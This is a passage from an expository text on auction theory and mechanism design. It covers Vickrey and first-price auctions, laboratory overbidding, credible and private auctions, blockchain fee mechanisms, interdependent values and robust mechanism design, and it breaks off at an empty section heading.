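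Whether it is also the only rationalizable choice depends on the size of *b*. In the first round, a player can conjecture any gap between −1 and 1, so its own action can differ from its type by up to |*b*|. The other player knows this, so in the next round the largest possible difference falls to *b*², then to |*b*|³, and so on. If |*b*| is less than 1, the difference goes to zero and only $a_i=t_i$ survives. At *b* = 0.5, for example, it is below one thousandth after ten rounds. If |*b*| is 1 or more, no action is ever deleted, because a player can justify any action with some conjecture about the other.

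## Sealed-bid auctions with private values

When *b* is zero in the matching game above, a player does best to set its action equal to its type, whatever it believes about the other players. An auctioneer can give bidders the same incentive by changing only the rule that sets the price the winner pays.

In a sealed-bid auction for a single item, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bid wins. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid. In a second-price auction it pays the highest losing bid. A bidder's type is its private value for the item, meaning the most it would pay. The winner's payoff is its value minus the price, and the losers get zero.

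### The first-price auction

A bidder who bids its full value in a first-price auction cannot gain, because it would pay exactly what the item is worth to it. Bidders therefore bid less than their values. A lower bid increases the gain from winning but reduces the chance of winning, and the best bid depends on how high the rivals are likely to bid.

Let there be *n* bidders whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let every rival bid (*n* − 1)/*n* times its value. A bidder with value *v* who bids *b* beats a given rival if that rival's value is below *nb*/(*n* − 1). The expected gain is the gain from winning times the chance of beating all *n* − 1 rivals:

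$$(v-b)\left(\frac{nb}{n-1}\right)^{n-1}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *b* to zero gives (*n* − 1)(*v* − *b*) = *b*, and therefore

$$b=\frac{n-1}{n}\,v.$$

When a bidder's rivals follow the rule, the bidder's best reply is to follow it too, so the rule is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. A bidder with value 0.6 bids 0.3 against one rival, 0.48 against four and 0.54 against nine. Each bid equals the average of the highest rival value, given that all the rivals' values are below 0.6.

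The formula holds only for these beliefs. In the next table, the bidder still has a value of 0.6 and a single rival, but the bidder's beliefs about that rival vary.

| Belief about the rival | Rival's possible bids | Best bid | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value between 0 and 1, bids half of it | 0 to 0.5 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Value between 0 and 0.5, bids half of it | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% |
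| Value between 0.5 and 1, bids half of it | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.425 | 70% |
| Value between 0.5 and 1, bids three quarters of it | 0.375 to 0.75 | 0.4875 | 30% |

In the last two rows, the bidder has the same belief about the rival's value, and only the rival's bidding differs. How the rival bids depends on what it believes about this bidder, so Harsanyi's regress of expectations arises again. The equilibrium is not ex post either. A bidder who wins with a bid of 0.3 and then learns that the rival had a value of 0.2 and bid 0.1 will wish it had bid 0.11.

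### The second-price auction

In the second-price auction, which William Vickrey proposed in 1961, bidding one's value is a dominant strategy. To see why, let *m* be the highest rival bid and *v* the bidder's value.

- If *m* is below *v*, a bid of *v* wins and gains *v* − *m*. Any other bid above *m* gives the same gain, and a bid below *m* loses it.
- If *m* is above *v*, a bid of *v* loses and gets zero. Any other bid below *m* also gets zero, and a bid above *m* wins at a price higher than the item is worth.
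- If *m* equals *v*, every bid gets zero, because winning at that price brings no gain.

No bid does better than *v* in any of the three cases. The rivals' bids set the price, and a bidder's own bid only determines whether it buys at that price. This holds regardless of how many rivals there are, what they value the item at, or whether they bid sensibly. Vickrey saw a practical benefit in this, since bidders need only work out what the item is worth to them, without researching their rivals.

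In the uniform case, first-price and second-price auctions give the seller the same expected revenue, (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) with *n* bidders, or one third with two. The winner of a second-price auction pays the highest rival value, while the winner of a first-price auction pays the average of that value, given that it is below the winner's own.

In a second-price auction, bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy for each bidder, but bidders can still gain by colluding. If two bidders value an item at 10 and 8, the one with the lower value can agree to bid zero in return for a share of the 8 that the other saves.

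Truthful bidding is not the only equilibrium of a second-price auction. With two bidders and values between 0 and 1, it is also an equilibrium for the first to always bid 1 and the second to always bid 0. The first wins and pays nothing, and the second could win only by paying 1, which is at least its value. Each bid is a best response whatever the bidders' values, so this equilibrium also holds under every prior. But it is fragile, because the second bidder would miss a chance to profit if the first ever bid below the second's value. The item may also go to the bidder who values it less.

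Under truthful bidding in a second-price auction, each bid equals the bidder's value, so a seller who opens the envelopes learns every value exactly. A bidder can ignore its beliefs about others when choosing its bid, but the bid still reveals its value to anyone who sees it. First-price bids reveal just as much to anyone who knows the bidding rule. In the uniform example with two bidders, a bid of 0.3 means a value of 0.6.

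### Overbidding in the laboratory

Real bidders often don't bid their value, even though doing so is the dominant strategy in a second-price auction. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, ran auctions for cash with business and economics students at the University of Houston. Five or ten subjects bid in each auction, with values drawn uniformly between $0 and $28.30, and afterwards they saw everyone's bids and values. In second-price auctions with five bidders, 67.2 per cent of bids were above the bidder's value, 27 per cent were within five cents of it and 5.7 per cent were below. With ten bidders, 57.9 per cent were above.

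The students did respond to the rules. In first-price auctions, about 90 per cent of bids were below value, and each of the ten subjects who bid in a small and a large market at the same time bid more, on average, in the large one. Still, most first-price bids were higher than the formula (*n* − 1)/*n* predicts. Risk aversion could explain that, because a higher bid raises the chance of winning. It cannot explain overbidding in a second-price auction, where bidding one's value is best whatever one's attitude to risk.

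Kagel and Levin attribute the overbidding to an illusion and weak feedback. A higher bid seems to improve the chance of winning at little cost, since someone else's bid sets the price. Overbidding loses money only when the highest rival bid falls between the bidder's value and their bid. With five bidders, winners lost money about a quarter of the time, and a bidder's chance of a loss in any one auction was about 5 per cent. Only 2 of 21 subjects bid exactly their value in at least the last five rounds.

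Overbidding largely disappears in an ascending auction, also called an English auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left. If bidders simply choose a price at which to quit, this is the same choice as a sealed bid in a second-price auction, and the dominant strategy is to quit at one's value. Yet Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, found that ascending auctions matched the theory after a brief learning period, while second-price auctions went on producing prices above the prediction. (Affiliated values are private values that tend to be high or low together. The argument for dominance makes no use of independence, so it still applies.)

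### Obviously dominant strategies

A mechanism is strategy-proof if telling the truth is a dominant strategy. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) defines a stricter condition, obvious dominance. A strategy is obviously dominant if, for any alternative strategy, the best possible outcome of the alternative is no better than the worst possible outcome of the original, starting from the first point at which the two call for different actions.

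In an ascending auction, a bidder who values an item at $10 can see what to do without thinking about the rivals. If the price is $7, quitting gives a payoff of zero, and staying until $10 gives zero at worst. If the price is $12, quitting still gives zero, but staying can bring only zero or a loss.

Suppose a bidder in a sealed second-price auction values the item at $10 and compares bidding $10 with bidding $11. A bid of $11 could win at, say, $4, for a gain of $6, while a bid of $10 could lose and gain nothing. Bidding $10 is dominant, but it is not obviously dominant, because the best outcome from bidding $11 is better than the worst outcome from bidding $10. To recognise that it is dominant, the bidder has to consider each possible rival bid separately and notice, for example, that both bids would gain $6 against a rival bid of $4. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly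 when a person who cannot reason case by case in this way can still recognise it as dominant.

A mechanism that passes the test also has some protection against collusion. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), no group can deviate together from an obviously strategy-proof mechanism in a way that makes every member strictly better off. The bidders with values 10 and 8 can still profit from their deal if one pays the other afterwards, outside the mechanism.

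Li tested the idea at Ohio State University with 144 subjects in fixed groups of four, eighteen groups for each format. Earlier comparisons were small, and the 1987 experiment had only two groups per format. Each subject's value was the sum of a draw common to the group, between $10 and $110, and a private one between $0 and $20. Li measured the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which should be zero. In the first five rounds the average gap was $8.04 in sealed second-price auctions and $3.19 in ascending ones. In the next five it was $4.99 and $1.77. These errors are large, since a winner should expect to make only about $4.

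Subjects might have been more familiar with ascending auctions, so Li added an unfamiliar variant in which the highest bidder wins only by beating the second-highest bid by at least a random amount, between $0 and $3, that nobody knows beforehand. The ascending version still had less than half the error of the sealed one.

But the ascending auction also differs from the sealed one in that bidders watch a clock and, in Li's version, see how many rivals remain. Experimenters in Berlin later separated these features. In one treatment, subjects submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock rise and remove each bidder when it reached their bid. Since nobody can act while the clock runs, the game is still a sealed second-price auction and truthful bidding is no more obvious than before. Even so, *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) reports that this passive clock removes about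 half of the difference in errors between the two auctions. Showing how many rivals remained accounted for most of the rest. Letting subjects bid live, the one change that makes truthful bidding obviously dominant, accounted for only 12 per cent, which was not statistically significant, though it did help in the first rounds, before subjects had any experience.

*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* attributes the clock's effect to its prompting bidders to consider whether the next small step is worth taking, a comparison that choosing a single number for a sealed bid does not prompt. If this is right, sellers who cannot run live auctions could still reduce mistakes by replaying sealed bids on a clock.

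### Sellers who can cheat

Vickrey's argument assumes that the seller charges the second-highest bid, but a seller who alone sees the bids may charge more. Akbarpour and Li (2018), in *Credible Mechanisms*, describe an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted using the full mail bid of an elderly regular customer on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. They also cite online advertising auctions in which sellers raised the minimum price after the bids had come in.

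In Akbarpour and Li's model, the seller communicates with each bidder privately and can break the rules as long as no single bidder could detect it. They call such a deviation safe, and they call an auction credible if the seller earns at least as much by following the rules as by any safe deviation. A second-price auction is not credible, because the seller can charge $99 to a winner who bid $100 even if the second-highest bid was lower, and the winner can't rule out that someone else bid $99. Once bidders suspect that the price will be close to their own bid, they are in effect in a first-price auction and again need beliefs about their rivals.

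A first-price auction is credible because the winner knows what it bid and will not pay more. An ascending auction is credible if it starts from the right minimum price. Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the item is worth nothing to the seller, so the best minimum is 0.5. If the second-to-last bidder quits at 0.6, the seller can stop there and receive 0.6, or invent a rival and push the price to 0.7. The remaining bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.6 to 1, so the bidder stays until 0.7 with probability 3/4, and the seller expects only 0.525. Starting at 0.5 matters because if the second-to-last bidder could quit at 0.3, the seller would gain by inventing a rival and pushing the price to 0.5, which brings 0.357 on average.

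Akbarpour and Li study auctions that maximise the seller's expected revenue and in which only the winner pays, assuming that bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution. They prove that such an auction can have any two of the properties static, strategy-proof and credible, but not all three. An auction is static if every bidder acts once, without information about the others' bids. The first-price auction is static and credible, the ascending auction is strategy-proof and credible, and the second-price auction is static and strategy-proof.

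Cryptography offers a way around the result. In a deferred revelation auction, bidders publish sealed digital bids and open them only after all bids are in. Anyone who fails to open a bid forfeits a deposit. The seller can still submit fake bids but must do so before seeing the real ones. According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), later work showed that any public broadcast channel can replace a blockchain, and extended the method to some sales of several items, under conditions on how bidders' values are distributed.

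Other recent work gives the seller more ways to cheat, which makes first-price auctions look less safe. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) allows the seller to make a secret deal with one bidder. First-price auctions can then fail even if the seller announces the rules publicly, because the other bidders cannot check whether the seller contacted someone beforehand.

In *Very Credible Auction* (2026), the seller can come back to the winner with a worse offer, perhaps much later or under another name. The seller can profit from this because bids reveal types. With two bidders and uniform values, the seller can infer from a bid of 0.4 that the item is worth 0.8 to the bidder. The seller can then call off the sale and offer the item through an intermediary at 0.75, and the bidder accepts because buying is still worthwhile. A bidder who foresaw this would not bid 0.4, so the equilibrium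 formula depends on the seller's commitment to honor the sale as well as on beliefs about the rivals.

### Who learns the bids

Even an honest seller may leak what it knows or use it in the next negotiation. Rivals can also draw conclusions from how an auction went. In *Private From Whom*, Gao and Tang (2026) compare auctions by what the seller and the bidders each learn. They include the descending auction, in which the price falls until someone claims the item. It is strategically equivalent to a sealed first-price auction because each bidder only chooses the price at which to claim.

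| Auction | What the seller learns | What a losing bidder learns | What the winner learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed first-price | every value | the winner's value is higher | the others' values are lower |
| Descending | the winner's value | the winner's exact value | the others' values are lower |
| Sealed second-price | every value | the winner's value is higher | the second-highest value |
| Ascending | every value except the winner's | the winner's value is higher | the second-highest value |

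Gao and Tang prove that privacy from the seller generally conflicts with privacy from the other bidders. In their smallest example, two bidders each have a value of 0 or 1, they bid 0 or 1/2 accordingly, and the first bidder wins ties. If the seller asks the first bidder and hears "1", the first bidder wins regardless of the second bidder's value. If the seller then doesn't ask the second bidder, the second bidder can work out the first one's value. If the seller does ask, it learns a value that it did not need. Every way of running this auction without outside help has one of these two flaws.

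Gao and Tang say that an auction method is on the privacy frontier if no other method with the same winners and prices reveals less to someone without revealing more to anyone else. The sealed first-price, descending and ascending auctions are on the frontier, but the sealed second-price auction is not. Suppose the winner has a value of 4 and pays 2. The seller learns from a sealed bid that the value is 4 rather than 3, although either value would give the same result. In an ascending auction the price would stop at 2, so the seller would not learn this, and the bidders would learn exactly what they learn from sealed bids.

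Sellers can also mix methods. For example, they can run a descending auction down to a set price, then take sealed bids if nobody has claimed the item. This better hides high values from the seller and low values from rivals.

Gao and Tang leave out cryptography and trusted intermediaries, which can do better if bidders trust them. They also assume that bidders do not change their bids to protect their privacy. This assumption is substantial because the dominance argument is based only on the item and the price. A bidder who fears that the seller will later use its true value against it has a reason to bid less, even in a second-price auction.

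### Auctions for space on a blockchain

All these difficulties arise together on blockchains, the shared public ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Users offer fees to have their transactions included in the next block, which has limited space. The miner, who assembles the block, chooses which transactions to include. The miner therefore runs the auction and profits from it, and can ignore bids, submit its own or make private deals with users.

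Suppose a block has room for one transaction and two users bid 10 and 7. In a second-price auction, the first user pays the miner 7. The miner could get the second user to bid 9 instead and share the extra 2 with that user. If the network destroyed the fee, as Ethereum does with part of its fees, the miner would no longer gain from a higher price, but would also lose nothing by ignoring the bid of 10. The second user's transaction could then go in for free, and the two could split a gain of 7.

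Chung and Shi (2021), in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, consider mechanisms in which truthful bidding is a dominant strategy for users, and in which the miner and any one user cannot jointly profit from a side contract. They prove that when block space is limited, the only such mechanism never includes any transaction and pays the miner nothing. This holds even if the mechanism chooses winners at random.

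Part of the reason is that the two conditions leave no revenue for the miner, even if space is unlimited. *Transaction Fee Mining and Mechanism Design* (2023) presents a version of this result. If truthful bidding is dominant, the user's chances of inclusion at each bid fix its payment, up to a constant. If the miner and the user cannot gain by a joint lie, the same chances also fix their net joint payment, which is the user's fee minus the miner's revenue, up to a constant. The miner's revenue therefore cannot depend on any user's bid, so it stays the same if the bids are lowered to zero one at a time. Users who bid zero pay nothing, so the revenue must be zero.

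With unlimited space, a mechanism can still work if the network sets a fixed price, includes everyone who will pay it and destroys the money. With limited space, a user who is left out can bribe the miner to take another's place. *Beyond Incentive Compatibility* (2026), which deals with coalitions that gain at another user's expense, uses the same manoeuvre in one of its proofs. The miner drops a winning bid, and a user who had no chance of inclusion submits a bid of the same amount. The miner's revenue stays the same, the accomplice gains, and the honest user loses its place.

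*Maximizing Miner Revenue in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2023) does not require truthful bidding to be a dominant strategy. It only has to be best on average over the other users' values, a condition called Bayesian incentive compatibility. A cryptographic protocol also carries out the rules, so the miner cannot read the bids and then choose among them. Under these assumptions, and if enough users are honest, the miner can earn revenue, which would be impossible if truthful bidding had to be dominant. With limited space, however, this works only if the miner conspires with no more than one user. If the miner can conspire with two or more, any mechanism that satisfies the conditions exactly leaves the users with no total gain, so the designer has to accept some small profitable manipulations. Users also need to know how one another's values are distributed, which Vickrey's auction does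 not require.

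## Auctions in which one bidder's information affects another's value

In Vickrey's auction, bidders can ignore one another only if each knows how much the item is worth to it. Two companies bidding for the right to drill for oil on a piece of land don't know its value. Each has run its own geological test and would revise its estimate if it saw the other's results, so their values are interdependent.

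A simple model has two bidders with private signals θ₁ and θ₂ between 0 and 1. To bidder *i*, whose rival is bidder *j*, the item is worth

$$v_i=\theta_i+\gamma\,\theta_j.$$

The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the rival's information affects a bidder's value. At γ = 0 values are private, and at γ = 1 the item is worth the same to both bidders.

### Why no bid is dominant

Let γ be 0.5 and let the first bidder's signal be 0.6, so that the item is worth between 0.6 and 1.1 to that bidder, depending on the rival's signal. Suppose that the rival bids 0.8 in a second-price auction. If the rival's signal is 0.2, the item is worth 0.7 and the first bidder should bid less than 0.8. If the rival's signal is 0.5, the item is worth 0.85 and the first bidder should bid more than 0.8. No single bid is right in both cases, so the first bidder has no dominant strategy. With private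 values, the reason for the rival's bid would not matter, because the rival's signal would not affect the item's value to the first bidder.

*Fair Division with Interdependent Values* (2023) explains that if one bidder misreports its signal, another may not know its own value. As a result, no auction that responds to the signals can make honest reporting the best strategy against every possible report.

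### The generalised Vickrey auction

Honesty can still be an ex post equilibrium. In the generalised Vickrey auction, the bidders report their signals, the higher report wins, and the winner pays (1 + γ) times the other report. If the rival reports honestly, winning brings bidder *i* a gain of

$$\theta_i+\gamma\theta_j-(1+\gamma)\theta_j=\theta_i-\theta_j.$$

Bidder *i* therefore wants to win when its signal is higher than the rival's and lose when it is lower. An honest report achieves this, and no other report can change the price bidder *i* pays if it wins. This holds for every pair of signals, so honesty is an ex post equilibrium and, by the every-prior theorem, an equilibrium under any prior. The winner pays what the item would be worth to it if its signal equaled the rival's.

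The proof assumes that the rival reports honestly. If the rival has signal θⱼ but reports *r*, bidder i's payoff from winning is θᵢ + γθⱼ − (1 + γ)*r*, so an honest bidder can win at a loss or lose when winning would have been profitable. The table shows this for a bidder with signal 0.6 and γ = 0.5.

| Rival's signal | Rival's report | Value to the bidder | Price | Result of reporting 0.6 | Better report |
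|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | wins and gains 0.20 | none |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.825 | wins and loses 0.025 | below 0.55, for a payoff of 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.10 | 1.05 | does not win, gets 0 | above 0.7, for a gain of 0.05 |

Against a report of *r*, the bidder can always do best by reporting θᵢ + γ(θⱼ − *r*). This is the rule from the matching game with γ in place of *b*. In that game, repeated deletion left only honesty when *b* was below 1. The auction does not give such a clean result, because many different reports lead to the same outcome against a given rival and so do equally well. As in the second-price auction, there is also an equilibrium in which one bidder always reports 1 and the other always reports 0. According to *Price of Anarchy of Simple Auctions with Interdependent Values* (2020), such equilibria can be very wasteful. In some settings with *n*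 bidders, every auction that gives the item to the bidder with the highest value according to the bids has an equilibrium in which the highest value exceeds the winner's by a factor proportional to *n*.

The seller can remove these equilibria by making every report slightly affect the outcome, for example through a small random sale in which a higher report raises both the chance of winning and the price. This works only if the bidders' values don't depend too much on one another. Bergemann and Morris proved that a designer who wants every equilibrium on every type space to come close to the goal needs both ex post truthfulness and limited interdependence. Their *Robust implementation in direct mechanisms* (2009) derives the limits for the linear model. Honesty is an ex post equilibrium of the efficient auction if γ is below 1. With *n* bidders, it is the only outcome that survives if γ is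 below 1/(*n* − 1), or 0.25 with five bidders, because each bidder can suspect all *n* − 1 others of misreporting.

### Bids that depend on the rival's value

In the generalised Vickrey auction, the seller has to know γ to set the price. Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, avoid this by letting each bidder submit a schedule of bids, one for each value the item might have to the rival. With γ = 0.5, a bidder with signal 0.6 can work out that the item is worth 0.45 to it plus half of what it is worth to its rival. For a bidder with signal 0.4, the schedule is 0.3 plus half of the rival's value. Both schedules hold only if the item is worth 0.8 to the first bidder and 0.7 to the second, so the first bidder wins. It pays 0.6, because the second bidder's schedule gives a bid of 0.6 when the item is worth 0.6 to the first. This equals the generalised Vickrey price of 1.5 times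 0.4, but the seller calculates it without using γ or the signals. The bidders still need to know how their values depend on one another's, which Dasgupta and Maskin consider a strong assumption.

With only two bidders, an ordinary second-price auction would have been enough. If both bid 1 + γ times their signal, the result is the same as in the generalised auction, and *An Ex-Post Efficient Auction* credits Maskin with showing in 1992 that this holds more generally for two bidders. With three, single bids can fail. In Dasgupta and Maskin's example the values are

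$$v_1=s_1+\tfrac12 s_2+\tfrac14 s_3,\qquad v_2=s_2+\tfrac14 s_1+\tfrac12 s_3,\qquad v_3=s_3.$$

Suppose the first two signals are both 1. If the third is 0.8, the item is worth 1.70 to the first bidder and 1.65 to the second. If the third is 1.2, it is worth 1.80 to the first and 1.85 to the second. The item should go to a different bidder in each case, but neither of the two can see the third signal, so the same one bids more in both cases.

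Schedules solve this problem only if a bidder's signal affects its own value more than it affects a rival's, at least where the two are tied for the highest value. This condition, called single crossing, holds in the linear model when γ is below 1. Dasgupta and Maskin show what goes wrong without it, using an example of two drillers who can sell oil at 4 per unit. The first has a fixed cost of 1 and a cost of 2 per unit, and the second has a fixed cost of 2 and a cost of 1 per unit. With *s* units in the ground, the land is worth 2*s* − 1 to the first and 3*s* − 2 to the second, and only the first knows *s*. At 0.8 units the first driller should get the land (0.6 against 0.4), and at 1.2 units the second should (1.6 against 1.4).

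To get the first driller to report that it found 1.2 units, the seller must compensate it for giving up the land. No payment works, because the compensation must be at least 1.4 to keep a driller that found 1.2 from claiming 0.8, and at most 0.6 to keep a driller that found 0.8 from claiming 1.2.

### The Wilson critique and the bidders' surplus

Dasgupta and Maskin were following the Wilson doctrine, named after Robert Wilson. He argued in the 1980s that trading rules should not depend on the probabilities that traders assign to one another's preferences, because a designer can't expect to know them and the traders may not agree on them. He expected game theory to progress by "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge", in a passage that Bergemann and Morris (2012) quote in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*. Leonid Hurwicz had asked in 1972 for mechanisms that do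 not depend on such distributions. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) recounts that Vladimir Burkov's school in Moscow traditionally described unknown types by a set of possible types, without assigning probabilities, and planned for the worst case.

Following the doctrine can greatly reduce a seller's revenue, because a seller who knows the bidders' beliefs can profit from them. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, characterised the cases in which a seller can expect to earn as much as if it could see what every bidder was willing to pay.

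Suppose two bidders each value an item at 6 or 10 with equal probability, and their values match with probability 3/4. In a second-price auction, a bidder with value 10 gains 4 when the rival's value is 6, which happens a quarter of the time, so its expected gain is 1. A bidder with value 6 gains nothing. The seller then adds a side bet for each bidder that depends only on the rival's report. The bidder receives 0.5 if the rival reports 6 and pays 1.5 if the rival reports 10.

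- A bidder with value 6 expects 0.75 · 0.5 − 0.25 · 1.5 = 0 from the bet, so it is willing to take part.
- A bidder with value 10 expects 0.25 · 0.5 − 0.75 · 1.5 = −1, which cancels its expected gain from the auction.

The bidders' expected gain is zero, and the seller's expected revenue rises from 7.5 to 8.5, the whole expected value of the sale. Honest bidding is still a dominant strategy, since no bidder can influence their own bet. But whether to take part now depends entirely on beliefs. A bidder with value 6 who believes the chance of a match is 0.7 expects to lose 0.1 and stays away.

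The bets grow as the correlation weakens. If the values match with probability 0.51, the bidder has to receive 48.02 when they match and pay 49.98 when they don't, for an item worth at most 10. A bidder who thinks the probability is 0.50 expects to lose 0.98. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) reports a result by Jacques Robert that extraction fails if bidders are risk-averse or if there is a limit on how much they can be made to pay.

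Still, in theory, almost any correlation is enough for full extraction. The condition is that no type's beliefs are a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) explains that for each type there is then a bet on which that type expects to break even and every other type expects to lose. R. Preston McAfee and Philip Reny extended the result to a continuum of types, where the seller can make each bidder's surplus arbitrarily small. Cremer and McLean (1985), in *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist*, had already found conditions for full extraction in an ex post equilibrium when one buyer's value depends on another's characteristics.

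Few economists take this as advice to sellers. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) lists the commonly criticized assumptions, including that bidders are risk neutral and that both the seller and the bidders know the distribution exactly. It argues that the seller's knowledge matters less than critics think, since data from past sales can replace some of it, and that critics should focus on the bidders' precise beliefs and on the requirement that bidders agree to take part before they know how the bet will end.

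Zvika Neeman found a further weakness, which is that full extraction relies on a bidder's beliefs revealing its value. They do in the example, because anyone who thinks the rival has probably drawn 6 must have drawn 6 too. Suppose instead that some bidders with value 10 also assign probability 3/4 to a rival with value 6. They expect to gain 3 from the auction and nothing from the bet, and the seller can't charge them more without driving away the bidders with value 6. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) shows that whether full extraction is typical or exceptional depends on the family of priors considered. It is typical if the number of types is fixed and finite. In a convex family, which contains every mixture of its members, it is exceptional as long as at least one prior in the family lets bidders with the same beliefs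 have different preferences.

### Mechanisms that work on every type space

In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) turned Wilson's advice into a mathematical problem by asking what a designer can achieve if the mechanism has to work on every type space, where a bidder's type includes its signal, its beliefs, and its beliefs about beliefs. They prove that, in what they call separable environments, a designer can achieve a goal on every type space only if an ex post truthful mechanism, in which truth-telling is an equilibrium under every prior, can achieve it too. This holds even though the designer may use mechanisms that ask bidders what they believe and adjust the payments accordingly. With private values, an ex post truthful mechanism is one in which truth-telling is a dominant strategy. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) applies the same requirement to contracts that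 have to work under every common prior, so insisting on common priors does not relax it.

An environment is separable if the designer wants one particular outcome at each type profile. It is also separable if each player's payoff is their value minus what they pay and the designer can set any payments.

In the auction, the argument from all beliefs to all type profiles fixes one bidder's signal at a time. Suppose the rival's signal is 0.4, and take a type space in which the first bidder can have any signal but is always certain that the rival's is 0.4. All the first bidder's types then have the same beliefs, so no bet can distinguish them. As in the proof of the every-prior theorem, only the payoff when the rival's signal is 0.4 matters. If the mechanism works on this type space, its payments make honesty best for the first bidder when the rival's signal is 0.4. The same argument gives payments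 for every other signal of the rival, and then for the second bidder. Combining these payments gives one mechanism in which honesty is best at every pair of signals.

Combining the payments is delicate because each set comes from a different type space. If payments must add up to zero, as when partners divide a business among themselves, the combined mechanism may not balance even if each original one does. This is why the equivalence fails in some cases with budget balance. It can also fail if the designer would accept any of several outcomes. The choice among them can then depend on the players' beliefs, and choices from different type spaces may be incompatible.

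In an earlier version of *Robust Mechanism Design*, Morris and Bergemann (2004) explain that when payments are unlimited, the designer can use bets to learn everyone's beliefs at no cost. The designer then only has to ensure that types with the same beliefs but different preferences have no incentive to imitate each other.

In the two-bidder auction, ex post truthfulness and efficiency almost completely determine the payments. For a given report by the rival, all winning reports must carry the same payment, and so must all losing reports, because bidders would otherwise choose the cheapest. The winning payment must exceed the losing payment by (1 + γ) times the rival's report, or a bidder close to a tie would lie. The seller can add only a fee that depends on the rival's report, which has the same form as the side bet above. This fee gives bidders no reason to lie. But a bidder with signal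 0 never wins, so it will stay out if it is certain that the rival's report will trigger a charge. A seller who wants everyone to take part, whatever they believe, must therefore drop the fee.

A seller who runs a dominant-strategy auction gives up revenue if the bidders' beliefs would have let the seller profit from a bet with them. Whether this is sensible depends on how the seller deals with not knowing those beliefs. In 2007, Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely gave conditions under which a dominant-strategy auction is best for a seller who judges each auction by its worst case over the bidders' possible beliefs. Zhou (2025) extends the result to a wider class of problems that allow monetary payments.

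### Signals with more than one part

A drilling company's private information may concern the amount of oil, which matters to every bidder, and also its own costs, which matter only to itself. Let each bidder's signal have a private part *p* and a shared part *c*, both between 0 and 1, and let the item be worth

$$v_i=p_i+c_i+\tfrac12 c_j.$$

Suppose that both parts of the second bidder's signal are 0.4. If the first bidder has *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.2, the item is worth 1.0 to the first bidder and 0.9 to the second. If the first bidder has *p* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.6, the item is worth 1.0 to the first bidder and 1.1 to the second. An efficient auction would give the item to the first bidder in the first case and to the second bidder in the other. But the first bidder has the same interests in both cases, so no price can make it win in the first and lose in the second. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude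 that no auction is efficient in general once signals have several dimensions.

Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) prove a much stronger result in *The Limits of ex post Implementation*. When signals are multidimensional and values are interdependent, the only deterministic rules that are ex post implementable for generic preferences are constant rules, which choose the same outcome whatever anyone reports. "Generic" means that exceptions exist, but a slight change in preferences almost always eliminates them.

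Suppose two agents face two outcomes, such as building a shared pipeline or not building it. If the second agent's signal is held fixed, the first agent faces a fixed price for the pipeline and gets it when it is worth more than that to the first agent. The first agent must therefore be indifferent where the decision switches, and by the same reasoning so must the second. Along this border, one part of the first agent's signal can rise while another falls, and the rate at which one offsets the other must be the same for both agents, after allowing for the prices. One-dimensional signals have no separate parts to trade off, so this restriction doesn't arise. With more dimensions, the condition becomes a system of differential equations that generic preferences don't satisfy.

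The proof needs at least two agents who care about the difference between any two outcomes. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, points out that an ordinary auction doesn't meet this condition, because a losing bidder doesn't care whether a rival gets the item or nobody does. He constructs an ex post truthful auction for multidimensional signals in which each bidder faces a personal price, set by the others' reports. The price is calculated for the worst case of how the bidder's signal divides into parts.

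In the example, the first bidder needs a total *p* + *c* above 1.1 to win. At 1.1 its shared part could be as high as 1, which would make the item worth 1.3 to each bidder. Its actual total is 0.8, so it does not win. The second bidder's total is also 0.8, and it would need more than 1.2 or 1.0, depending on the case, so it does not win either. The seller therefore keeps an item worth at least 1.0 to one of the bidders. Bikhchandani's auction has this drawback when the two highest values are close together.

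Other papers relax the requirements. In *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (2007), Jehiel and the same colleagues require only that each agent's strategy be best given what the mechanism reveals to it, and show by example that this need not be generically impossible. *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (2019) does not require full efficiency. It shows that ex post truthful auctions can secure a fixed share of the best possible total value, even without single crossing, if a rise in one signal matters less when the other signals are high.

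In Claudio Mezzetti's two-stage mechanism, agents report their signals, the designer chooses an outcome, and the agents then report how much they got from it. In the oil example, the seller could promise the first driller whatever profit the second one reports. With 1.2 units in the ground, the first driller would get 1.6 by honestly giving up the land and 1.4 by claiming it. With 0.8 units, it would get 0.6 by drilling and 0.4 by giving up the land, so it would be honest in both cases. But the second driller gains nothing by reporting its profit correctly. In *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Nath, Zoeter and colleagues (2015) regard this indifference as the weakness of Mezzetti's mechanism and design one for repeated decisions in which honesty is strictly best.

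### Beliefs close to the assumed ones

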